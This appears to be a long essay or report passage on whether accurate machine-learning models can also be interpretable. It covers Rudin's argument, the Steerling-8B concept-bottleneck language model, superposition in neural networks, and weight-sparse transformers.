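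These results count against Rudin's claim about neural networks, but they are weaker evidence of a large loss of accuracy, because an Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. A model whose error was slightly lower on every dataset would win every comparison. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) also reports how much lower the best method's error on each dataset was than a given model's, on average. This gap was 7.0 percent for TabPFN-3.5 and 11.0 percent for its predecessor, TabPFN-3, although their Elo ratings were 235 points apart. If the same proportions applied to an error rate of 20 percent, the newer model would gain less than one percentage point.

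The most accurate models for ordinary tabular data are now opaque. Their lead over interpretable models is consistent but may often be small. Whether the extra accuracy is worth having depends on the decision. An advertiser may want even the smallest gain, while a court has good reasons to prefer rules that a defendant can check.

### What readability can add

A benchmark also fixes the data in advance, so it can't measure one of the main benefits of a readable model, which is that it helps people find problems in the data. Rudin's team once had to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from old cable records and typed trouble tickets. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The team made larger gains by correcting problems in the data that power engineers noticed when they looked at the readable models.

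*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known case of this kind, a 1990s project that tried to predict pneumonia patients' risk of death so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. But a rule-based model trained on the same records contained the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

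The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients look low-risk. The researchers could have corrected this one problem in the neural network, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients.

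Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with some pairwise terms on pneumonia records. The dataset covers 14,199 patients and 46 variables, according to *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). The model was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried, and it clearly showed the asthma pattern. Doctors could remove the asthma term without changing the rest of the model.

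Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the rule made predictions on those records more accurate. This supports Rudin's side even when readable models score slightly worse, since part of an opaque model's lead may come from patterns that would be dangerous to act on.

But a readable model shows only how it works itself, and another equally good model may work differently. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* found that different algorithms for fitting additive models gave different insights into the same data. The FICO models also differed. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable, which measured how much of their available credit borrowers were using. The logistic regression's loss rose by 23 percent, while the two-layer additive model's loss did not change. A bank that read only one of these models could easily draw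 the wrong conclusion about what makes people default.

It is also unclear how much a simple model helps its users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people, many of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models made the same predictions using either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the calculation. People who saw a calculation with two facts were the best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see the calculation were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, which the researchers suspected was due to information overload.

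The participants were judging one apartment at a time, whereas the pneumonia researchers were experts looking for faults in a whole model. Readability may help much more with the second task. Large benchmarks can't show whether it does, because they measure simplicity by counting things such as coefficients or tree branches.

### Problems with little noise

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems, where the outcome depends partly on chance. Whether a photograph contains a chair does not depend on chance. Rudin counts computer vision and language as problems without such noise, and accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate both.

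Small differences in accuracy matter more when the data has less noise. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with 99 percent accuracy on 1,000 cases has a standard error of only 0.3 points, and a simpler model that scores one point lower makes twice as many mistakes. Rudin and colleagues add that if a complicated rule determines every label exactly, the Rashomon set can be extremely small. A standard collection of handwritten digits is one exception, because its categories are so distinct that almost any method works.

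The same reasoning explains why simplifying a finished black box is harder than training a simple model from scratch. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on chance, which no model can predict, so a simple model is no less accurate for missing it. But a trained network's output is completely determined by its input, so any difference between the network and a simple approximation is an error in the approximation.

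Language fits Rudin's division less neatly. A factual question may have one right answer, but many words could come next in most sentences, so predicting text is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition. Yet larger and more complicated models keep getting better at it, likely because of the amount of data. With ten million test cases at 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 0.013 percentage points, so even tiny improvements are measurable. A large enough training set also allows a model to learn subtle patterns without mistaking noise for them. Noise favours simple models when data are scarce, as in most hospitals and courts, but language models have far more data.

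For images, Rudin proposes making part of the network readable. A prototype network ends with a layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, and the weighted sum of these similarities determines the answer. It may classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it trained on. Rudin reports that such networks are roughly as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from.

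Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took a similar approach to the new models for tables, replacing the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels of known cases. Performance on 55 datasets stayed on par with existing models. The change may have been small, since Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, cite evidence that such models already end with simple comparisons of this kind. A doctor using the modified model could see which past patients a prediction depended on and how much each one counted. But the earlier layers determine which patients are similar, and they are as hard to understand as before.

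## The case that readable structure can be trained in at a small fixed cost

Rudin claims that simple models usually do as well as complicated ones, but she leaves language out of that claim. Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, thinks a language model can be large and complicated and still be readable. In its view, today's models are opaque because of how developers train them, not because they are capable. The company argues that if developers also reward a network for organising its activations around ideas people recognise, they can get a readable model at a small cost that doesn't grow with the model.

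In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) called this cost a "fixed tax". In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) gave the strongest evidence so far that the cost is fixed, using Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and a series of smaller models.

### Concept bottlenecks

Steerling-8B adapts the concept bottleneck model, a 2020 design that first estimates labelled concepts and then works out the answer from them. Developers need correct labels for both the concepts and the answers, because training penalises mistakes in either. In return, people can correct the model's concept estimates. If it mistakes a bird's grey wing for a brown one, a birdwatcher can correct the colour, and the model will work out the species again.

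A bottleneck can also become misleading while its answers stay accurate. If one loss trains both parts together, the network can reduce that loss by encoding extra information in the concept estimates, which researchers call concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Changing its value would alter the output exactly as the arithmetic predicts, but anyone who relied on the concept's name would misunderstand why. One remedy is to train the second part on the correct concept labels instead of the first part's estimates, so the estimates are less likely to pick up extra information.

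### A vocabulary of 33,732 concepts

A list of bird features is short, but a language model needs concepts for everything people write about. Guide Labs found no suitable list, so it built one automatically:

1. It sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million short passages. An existing language model tagged each passage with phrases describing its topic, purpose and tone, which produced about 14 million different tags.
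2. It sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. It then discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts.
3. It trained a smaller model to recognise these concepts and used it to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

The company then checked whether the names made sense to people. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55 percent of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17 percent. Raters then scored names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

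The names are therefore about as good as those people would write, but the labels on individual passages are less precise. A language model rated how relevant these labels were to new passages, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

### How an output splits into concepts

For each position in a text, the last layer of Steerling-8B produces 4,096 activations. In an ordinary model, the output layer turns these directly into a score for every possible token, and tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities. Guide Labs inserts a concept module before the output layer. It splits the activations into three parts:

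activations = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

For the labelled part, the module estimates how strongly each concept in the library is present, from 0 to 1. It multiplies each estimate by that concept's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training, and adds up the results. The unlabelled part works the same way with another 101,196 concepts, which nobody named in advance. The residual is what the concepts don't account for. Late in training, the developers limited each prediction to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts so people would have fewer to read.

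The output layer only multiplies and adds, so every token's score splits in the same way. Each concept contributes its estimated strength times the match between its direction and the token. Suppose the model has to continue "The judge questioned the", and these imaginary numbers make up its score for "defendant":

| Part | Strength | Match with "defendant" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials (labelled) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
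| Formal tone (labelled) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Football (labelled) | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| An unlabelled concept | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| Total score | | | 6.0 |

Setting "criminal trials" to zero and leaving everything else alone lowers the score to 2.4, so at this last step, changing what people can read changes the output.

The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if every concept were meaningless. To make the model use the concepts, Guide Labs trains the module together with the rest of the network and adds three penalties to the usual loss. The first penalizes wrong estimates of the labelled concepts, the second trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss, and the third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual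 at random so that the model relies on it less.

The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. Training therefore compares each label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the estimated probabilities of the concept at two tokens are 0.5 and 0.6, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's own estimates with the correct labels. Madsen and colleagues tested how much this matters on models with 1.5 billion weights. They had another language model rate how well each concept's name matched the words that the concept promoted. The rating reached about 3.7 out of 5 when labels continued to replace the estimates half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when the replacement was phased out. Changing this one training setting made the model more readable with no measurable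 loss of capability, which is good evidence that opacity depends on how a model is trained.

Steerling-8B writes by filling in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always working from left to right. Because it learns from text with hidden tokens, researchers can use a hidden token to represent missing information when they measure how much an output depends on a word in the prompt. The concept module doesn't need this way of writing, and Guide Labs also tested the module on ordinary left-to-right models.

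### Whether the cost grows

The scaling experiment compared left-to-right models and fill-in models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, the researchers set four computing budgets. At each budget they trained models in four to six sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and estimated which size would reach the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve to show how this lowest loss fell as the budget grew.

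With ten times as much computation, the loss of left-to-right models fell by about 13 percent without the concept module and 15 percent with it. For fill-in models, the loss fell by about 11 percent without the module and 15 percent with it. The models with the module were therefore catching up with the others as computation increased.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module imposes a small, fixed offset, not that concepts make large models better. The library was the same size for every model, so the module took up 89 percent of the weights in the smallest models, which put them at a special disadvantage. In Steerling-8B it takes up about 4 percent.

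The results are evidence against a growing penalty, but over a narrower range than the paper's summary suggests. The summary describes three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets listed for the experiment run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. No model without concepts used more than 10²⁰ operations, so the two kinds can be compared only over a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest model in the experiment, and Madsen and colleagues don't report a matching model without the module. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 they had extrapolated from small models, but that prediction was for models with concepts, so it doesn't show how much the concepts add to the loss.

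The loss in performance also depends on how strict the bottleneck is. When the researchers removed the residual, forcing everything through the concepts, a model with 1.5 billion weights did much worse. It chose a sensible ending for a passage about 31 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent with the residual, on a test where guessing gets 25 percent. Guide Labs kept the residual for this reason. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings of Ismail and colleagues, who described a module without a residual and reported only a small gap in performance. The later evidence suggests that the small loss applies to models that can still bypass their concepts.

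### Steerling-8B against its peers

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8 percent, so Steerling-8B was about 10 percent behind in relative terms. It scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2 percent) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3 percent) but well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3 percent).

The gap was wider after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4 percent for five peers.

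We can't tell how much of either gap comes from the concepts. Steerling-8B was trained with less computation than comparable models and on little mathematics or code at first. It also lost some general knowledge when the developers hid too many tokens late in training. These problems are unrelated to interpretability, and without them the model might have done much better. Training a model of the same size on the same data without a concept module would settle the question.

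The full-size run also had problems that had not appeared in the small tests. In the last third of pretraining, the labelled and unlabelled concepts began to carry overlapping information. The model also responded poorly when researchers amplified concepts to steer it, and roughly a third of the concepts they tried never became active at any strength.

This second problem matters because control is one of the main benefits that Guide Labs promises. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents concept control as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. Extra training on steering helped, and the finished base model scored 1.25 for expressing the chosen concept and 1.06 for writing quality, both on scales from 0 to 2. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on an earlier version, so steering produced more of the concept but worse text.

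### Whether larger models became easier to understand

Guide Labs also makes the more surprising claim that its models become more interpretable as they grow. It measures how accurately a model detects the labelled concepts, how little the labelled and unlabelled parts overlap, what share of each score comes from concepts, and how well each concept's name matches the words it promotes. All four measures improved with more computation in both kinds of model. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that concept detection and the separation of the two parts improved mainly with model size, while the match between names and words improved mainly with the amount of text.

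Training directly rewarded most of what these measures track, and larger models are better at most things that training rewards, so improvement on these measures is less surprising. The match with names is stronger evidence because the scaling experiment did not train for it directly. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5 on it, slightly below the 3.87 predicted from smaller models.

The results for overlap, where lower is better, were less consistent. Steerling-8B scored 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted from total computation alone. But it was worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula that treated model size and data separately, and that formula had fitted the small models better. After instruction training, the overlap rose to 2.86.

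Concepts accounted for 88 percent of the scores, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts. In the courtroom example, labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 83 percent of the score by this measure, and labelled ones alone for 63 percent. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If the labelled concepts add 3 points, the unlabelled ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 86 percent, even though they cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

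People can try to name the unlabelled concepts after training by looking at the words each concept promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports that these concepts were somewhat less coherent than the labelled ones, typically scoring 0.20 to 0.30 compared with 0.35 to 0.45, though the two groups' scores overlapped a good deal.

A critic on the forum LessWrong, in a post also titled *Steerling-8B*, warned that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The warning is not quite right about the last step, because the concepts' contributions are part of the score there. But the 32 layers of ordinary network before the module may already determine the word in ways that no concept describes, and the module would then only describe the result. Madsen and colleagues say they do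 not claim the whole model is understandable.

The design also assumes that each concept corresponds to one direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this assumption on common language models and found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly Hewitt applied it. Adding together two directions that each worked for one task could also steer the model towards an unrelated task. This can't happen in Steerling-8B's output layer, which only adds contributions up. But it could happen in earlier layers, where Guide Labs amplifies concepts to steer the model, so Hewitt's results cast more doubt on the steering than on the split.

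Even a perfect split might explain little about reasoning, because almost all the labelled concepts describe what a passage is about. If a model completes "17 × 24 =" with 408, a large contribution from "multiplication" helps explain why it wrote a number, but not why it wrote 408. "Criminal trials" would raise the score of "witness" about as much as that of "defendant". Steerling-8B also provides almost no evidence about models that reason at length, because its developers did not use reinforcement learning and it is weak at mathematics, scoring 10.4 percent on the harder of its two benchmarks in the subject.

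A direct test would check whether people who see the concept contributions can better predict what the model will do next, as in the measure Barez and colleagues define. The study with human raters tested only the concepts' names.

### Other readable designs

The survey by Gao and colleagues covers many other ways to build readable structure into language models. In a Backpack language model, each word has a fixed set of vectors for its different senses, and the model's output is a weighted sum of these vectors. People can inspect or edit a sense, but summing senses may not capture meanings that depend on how words interact. In a codebook model, each activation must be a combination of entries from a learned list. This needs no human labels, but researchers have tried it only on fairly small models and a few tasks.

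Other designs divide a layer into up to hundreds of thousands of small specialists and send each input to a few of them. A specialist that handles only one kind of input is easier to understand, but training can become unstable or leave many specialists almost unused. Researchers have tested most of the designs in the survey only at small or moderate sizes, which makes Steerling-8B unusual.

The extra computation needed to make a network readable seems to depend on how much of it people want to read. Researchers can trace a behaviour through the whole network in weight-sparse models, but these models need far more computation than dense ones. Steerling-8B needs far less computation for its level of performance, but its concepts cover only the last step. Its results are good evidence that developers can add a useful readable part to a large model, but weak evidence that they could make the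 rest readable with a similar amount of extra computation.

### Where the three views disagree

Cheng expects capability itself to make systems opaque. Rudin expects readable models to do just as well on many problems, and Guide Labs expects developers to be able to train in readable structure cheaply. Several questions of fact divide them:

1. Do efficient networks have to mix many concepts in the same neurons? Steerling-8B fits 134,928 concepts into 4,096 dimensions, so even its concepts must overlap. If keeping concepts apart always takes extra capacity, a fully readable network will cost much more than a readable last step.
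2. Do stronger models get harder to explain after training? They should if capability causes opacity. If the training recipe causes it, a stronger model could be as easy to explain as a weaker one, or easier.
3. Does reinforcement learning make written reasoning unreadable? Rewards for correct answers ignore readability, but models start out writing ordinary language, and training may give them little reason to stop.
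4. How much can models do without writing their reasoning down? The more they can do this way, the less people can learn from even a perfectly clear chain of thought.
5. What does it cost to keep reasoning readable? Guide Labs found no growing penalty for its concept module, but a limit on how a model writes its reasoning could interfere much more with its work.
6. Can a system that outperforms people still give answers that people can follow? If its best answers depend on ideas that people lack, making them easier to follow may also make them worse.

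## Whether efficient networks must mix many concepts in the same neurons

Steerling-8B has far more concepts than activations, so its concepts have to share neurons, and concepts in most other networks seem to share them too. If sharing makes a network more efficient, training for performance will tend to produce it, and a developer who forbids it will need a bigger network to perform as well. In very small models, we can calculate exactly when sharing improves efficiency. For language models the evidence is less direct, and much of it comes from researchers who trained networks to share neurons between concepts as little as possible.

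### Why sharing lowers the loss

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three facts about a sentence: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it is a question. Each fact is either on (1) or off (0). With one neuron per fact, the layer can store only two of them. It can store all three by giving each fact a direction in a plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

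| Fact | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In French | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Is a question | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The layer stores a sentence by adding the rows for the facts that are on. To read a fact back, the network multiplies the two stored numbers by the numbers in that fact's row, adds the products and replaces any negative result with zero. If only "in French" is on, the layer stores (1, 0). The reading for "in French" is then 1. The other two facts each give −0.5, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct.

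Errors occur only when at least two facts are on together. If two are on, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1, and the squared errors add up to 0.5. If all three are on, their rows cancel out, every fact reads as 0, and the squared errors add up to 3. When each fact is on with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected squared error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two facts their own neurons and always guess the average value, *p*, for the third, which gives an error of p(1 − p). Sharing gives a smaller error whenever *p* is below one third. If each fact is on 5 percent of the time, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and about 0.048, twelve times as much, with one fact left out. If each fact is on half the time, the error is 0.56 with sharing and only 0.25 with one fact left out.

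Replacing negative readings with zero is essential. Without it, every fact that was on would cause false readings of −0.5 for the other two. At *p* = 0.05 the expected error would be 0.079, which is worse than leaving a fact out.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a research review, uses these three directions as an example and notes that small trained networks have learned the same arrangement. Language suits this kind of sharing because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

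The saving makes the neurons harder to read. Neuron 1 has the value −0.5 both for a sentence that mentions a dog and for a question, so someone who looked only at that neuron couldn't tell the two apart.

However, neurons can also mix concepts without making the network more efficient. Suppose the layer stores two facts, one as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both facts, but the network can still recover them perfectly. Shi and colleagues don't count this as superposition, because the directions are still at right angles. So mixed neurons in a trained network don't prove that efficiency required the mixing. Some of it may be an accident of training that a developer could remove without losing efficiency.

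### Storing concepts and computing with them

A network also has to compute with its concepts, for example by combining "in French" and "is a question" into "is a question in French". Sharing neurons helps less with computation than with storage. If only a few features are on at once, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. Shi and colleagues contrast this with a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to carry out any task in a family of simple logical tasks. With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, such a network of width *m* can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. This limit is far lower than the one for storage, but it still allows a wide network to compute more outputs than it has neurons, so sharing can help with computation too.

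Training may not find such solutions even where they exist. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions, each of which returned its input if it was positive and zero otherwise. The network's loss was lower than if it had computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that some neurons were helping to compute more than one function. Researchers later linked this advantage to the set-up, which had slightly mixed the target outputs together. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

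On a clean version of the task, the network computed only half of the functions. Functions shared neurons only after the researchers replaced the squared error in the loss with a higher power, which penalises large errors more heavily. With the fourth power, each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 functions. Training for a lower loss can therefore lead to separate or shared neurons, depending on the loss. Language models train on another loss, so we can't infer from these experiments which outcome to expect in them.

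### Width and loss in language models

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a fairly regular curve. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that much of this is explained by superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Some features occurred often and others rarely, as with words in a language. They controlled how much the features shared dimensions by adjusting a setting that shrinks or grows the weights during training.

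With little sharing, a network stored only the most common features, and its loss came from the ones it left out. How quickly the loss fell as the network got wider depended on how common those features were. With a lot of sharing, the network stored every feature, and its loss came from their overlaps. When many directions are packed into *m* dimensions, their squared overlaps are typically about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves them. The loss also fell roughly as 1/*m*, unless a few features were much more common than the rest. At the same width, networks that shared more had lower losses.

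Liu and colleagues then looked for this pattern in four families of open language models, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and examined the last layer, which has a separate direction for every token. These models have to fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The squared overlaps were roughly proportional to 1/m. The researchers also fitted the models' losses with the formula

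loss = C / m^a + a part that does not depend on size

and found that the exponent *a* was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then remove about 47 percent of the part of the loss that depends on size, compared with 50 percent if the exponent were exactly 1.

This match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements support an account of only the last layer, not of what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their small networks leave out the layers that process text, which must also contribute to the loss. They also mention a different theory that predicts the same 1/m curve, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs. A better test, which Shi and colleagues propose, would check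 whether the overlaps predict how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the frequency of the features.

Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition during training so that smaller models can match larger ones. If they are right, developers have a direct reason to use training methods that make models harder to understand.

### An early attempt to separate concepts

Researchers can test whether networks need shared neurons by discouraging them and seeing how much performance suffers. In Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) did this by changing the function that turns each neuron's input into its output. The new function makes the neurons in a layer compete:

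output = input × (e^input ÷ the sum of e^input over all neurons in the layer)

Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a concept produces the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's output is 3.79, so nearly all of the signal gets through. If the concept instead produces (1, 1, 1, 1), each output is only 0.25. This creates pressure during training to concentrate each concept on one neuron.

The change by itself made the models worse, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, so the researchers added a step that rescales the outputs. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones. In blinded tests, more of their neurons seemed to correspond to a concept that people could name.

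But rescaling can also make weak signals strong again. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that lower activations can hide mixed neurons without eliminating them, as Elhage and colleagues had themselves noted. The small loss in performance may therefore mean that the network was still mixing concepts in the same neurons, but less visibly.

### Removing most of the connections

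Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a stricter approach with weight-sparse transformers. They removed nearly all of the connections that let concepts share neurons, rather than just discouraging the sharing. In an ordinary (dense) model, almost every weight is nonzero, so a concept can be spread over hundreds of neurons. If each neuron has only a few connections, spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs for other things.

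Their training procedure is the usual one, except that after each update it keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models end with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The researchers also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. They found that this helps, but an even tighter limit worsens the balance between capability and interpretability.

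In one of the 20 test tasks, the model must remember whether a variable began as a set or a string, and continue with ".add" or "+=" accordingly. In another, it must judge from a file's name whether a program will read the file or write to it.

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers give every node in the network an on-off switch, then train the switches to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes on as possible. They consider a circuit finished when its loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

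These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, and some were well isolated. In the quotation-mark circuit, the main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could find a circuit this isolated without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are more entangled. The one that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and further components add 1,217 more. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each one.

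Two of their results suggest that performance and readability do conflict to some extent. First, some nodes still mix concepts, especially on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues think a small amount of sharing may be fundamentally useful, but they also suggest that their models may be too narrow, with thousands of dimensions when keeping every concept apart might take millions. Second, training on more text lowered the overall loss but generally made the circuits larger, which supports the claim that models become less readable as training continues, at least for sparse models of this size.

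Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights eases the conflict, because each neuron then has fewer connections and training can arrange them in more ways. The conflict is therefore worst for a developer who can't use a larger model.

### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit helps people understand a model only if the model uses it. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But Drori found evidence that pruning can produce circuits that work differently from the original model.

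In one test, Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "when" after a phrase about a woman and "is" after a phrase about a man. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender, and the full model got 81 percent of those cases right. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target loss on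 the original examples. Many of these circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender, so they can't have worked the way the full model does.

A reply to Drori's post suggests that this can happen because pruning removes a very large number of nodes at once and can choose them so that the resulting errors cancel out in just the way the task requires. The reply recommends testing a circuit by removing many subsets of the nodes outside it, including subsets chosen to make the circuit fail. Drori concludes that the flaw lies in the pruning method rather than in sparse training.

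*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* avoids this problem by studying single weights instead of circuits. The study set each nonzero weight it tested to zero, one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. In one sparse model, for example, zeroing a weight changed predictions mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

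The researchers tested each rule on new text by putting the weight back in some places and leaving it out elsewhere. To pass, a rule had to meet two conditions. Putting the weight back only where the rule applied had to restore at least 75 percent of its effect, and putting it back only where the rule didn't apply could restore at most 25 percent. These are the shares of weights with a reliable rule:

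| Model | Weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

So the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend on the pruning method that Drori criticised. But at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

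### What separation costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computation of comparable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues have trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the expense of training "a terrible cost" and describes the need to train a new model as a drawback the team accepts in return for very clean circuits.

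We can't tell from the total how much of this extra computation comes from keeping concepts apart. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the computer multiplies by all of them, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are by zero. Better software could skip some of these multiplications. Gao and colleagues also report that many neurons stop being active during training, which wastes capacity. They expect both problems to improve, but still doubt that networks with zeros scattered through their weights can ever be as efficient as dense ones.

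Sparse training can sometimes save computation, though. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the level of sparsity that made the best use of computation, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with roughly 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. The researchers weren't trying to make the models readable, so this doesn't show that readability requires little extra computation.

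Korznikov and colleagues tried a different kind of sparsity, limiting how many neurons can be active at once without restricting the connections between them. They trained 35 small models on children's stories. In the main model, each layer has 8,192 of these neurons, and only the eight most active can pass on a signal at each position in the text.

To measure interpretability, a language model described what seemed to activate a neuron, then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate it. Random guessing would be right half the time. The language model was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 percent for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 66.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from limiting neuron activity rather than from the extra neurons.

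The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model needed eight times as many. This is a much smaller increase than 100 to 1,000 times the computation, although the two figures measure different things. From all 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that making the layers about 2.3 times wider lets a developer cut the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 without raising the loss. They point out that large language models often widen their layers by 8 to 64 times with a much smaller increase in computation, because they run only part of each layer for each token. They conclude that readable models might not have to perform worse.

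It is unclear whether this would hold for a large model. Children's stories involve few concepts, whereas *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of as many as 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That paper proposes a more efficient way to add very wide layers to a narrow network. Korznikov and colleagues also found that widening has limits. In their widest model with the tightest limit, 22.9 percent of the neurons were almost never active. Every layer still passes its results to the next through only 256 dimensions, so concepts that have their own neurons within a layer must share dimensions between layers.

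Korznikov and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, training a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the dense layer combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. The concepts began in separate neurons, and compressing the layer mixed them. This is good evidence that some mixing comes from making a network smaller, though a different training method might have mixed the concepts less.

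### Understanding ordinary models

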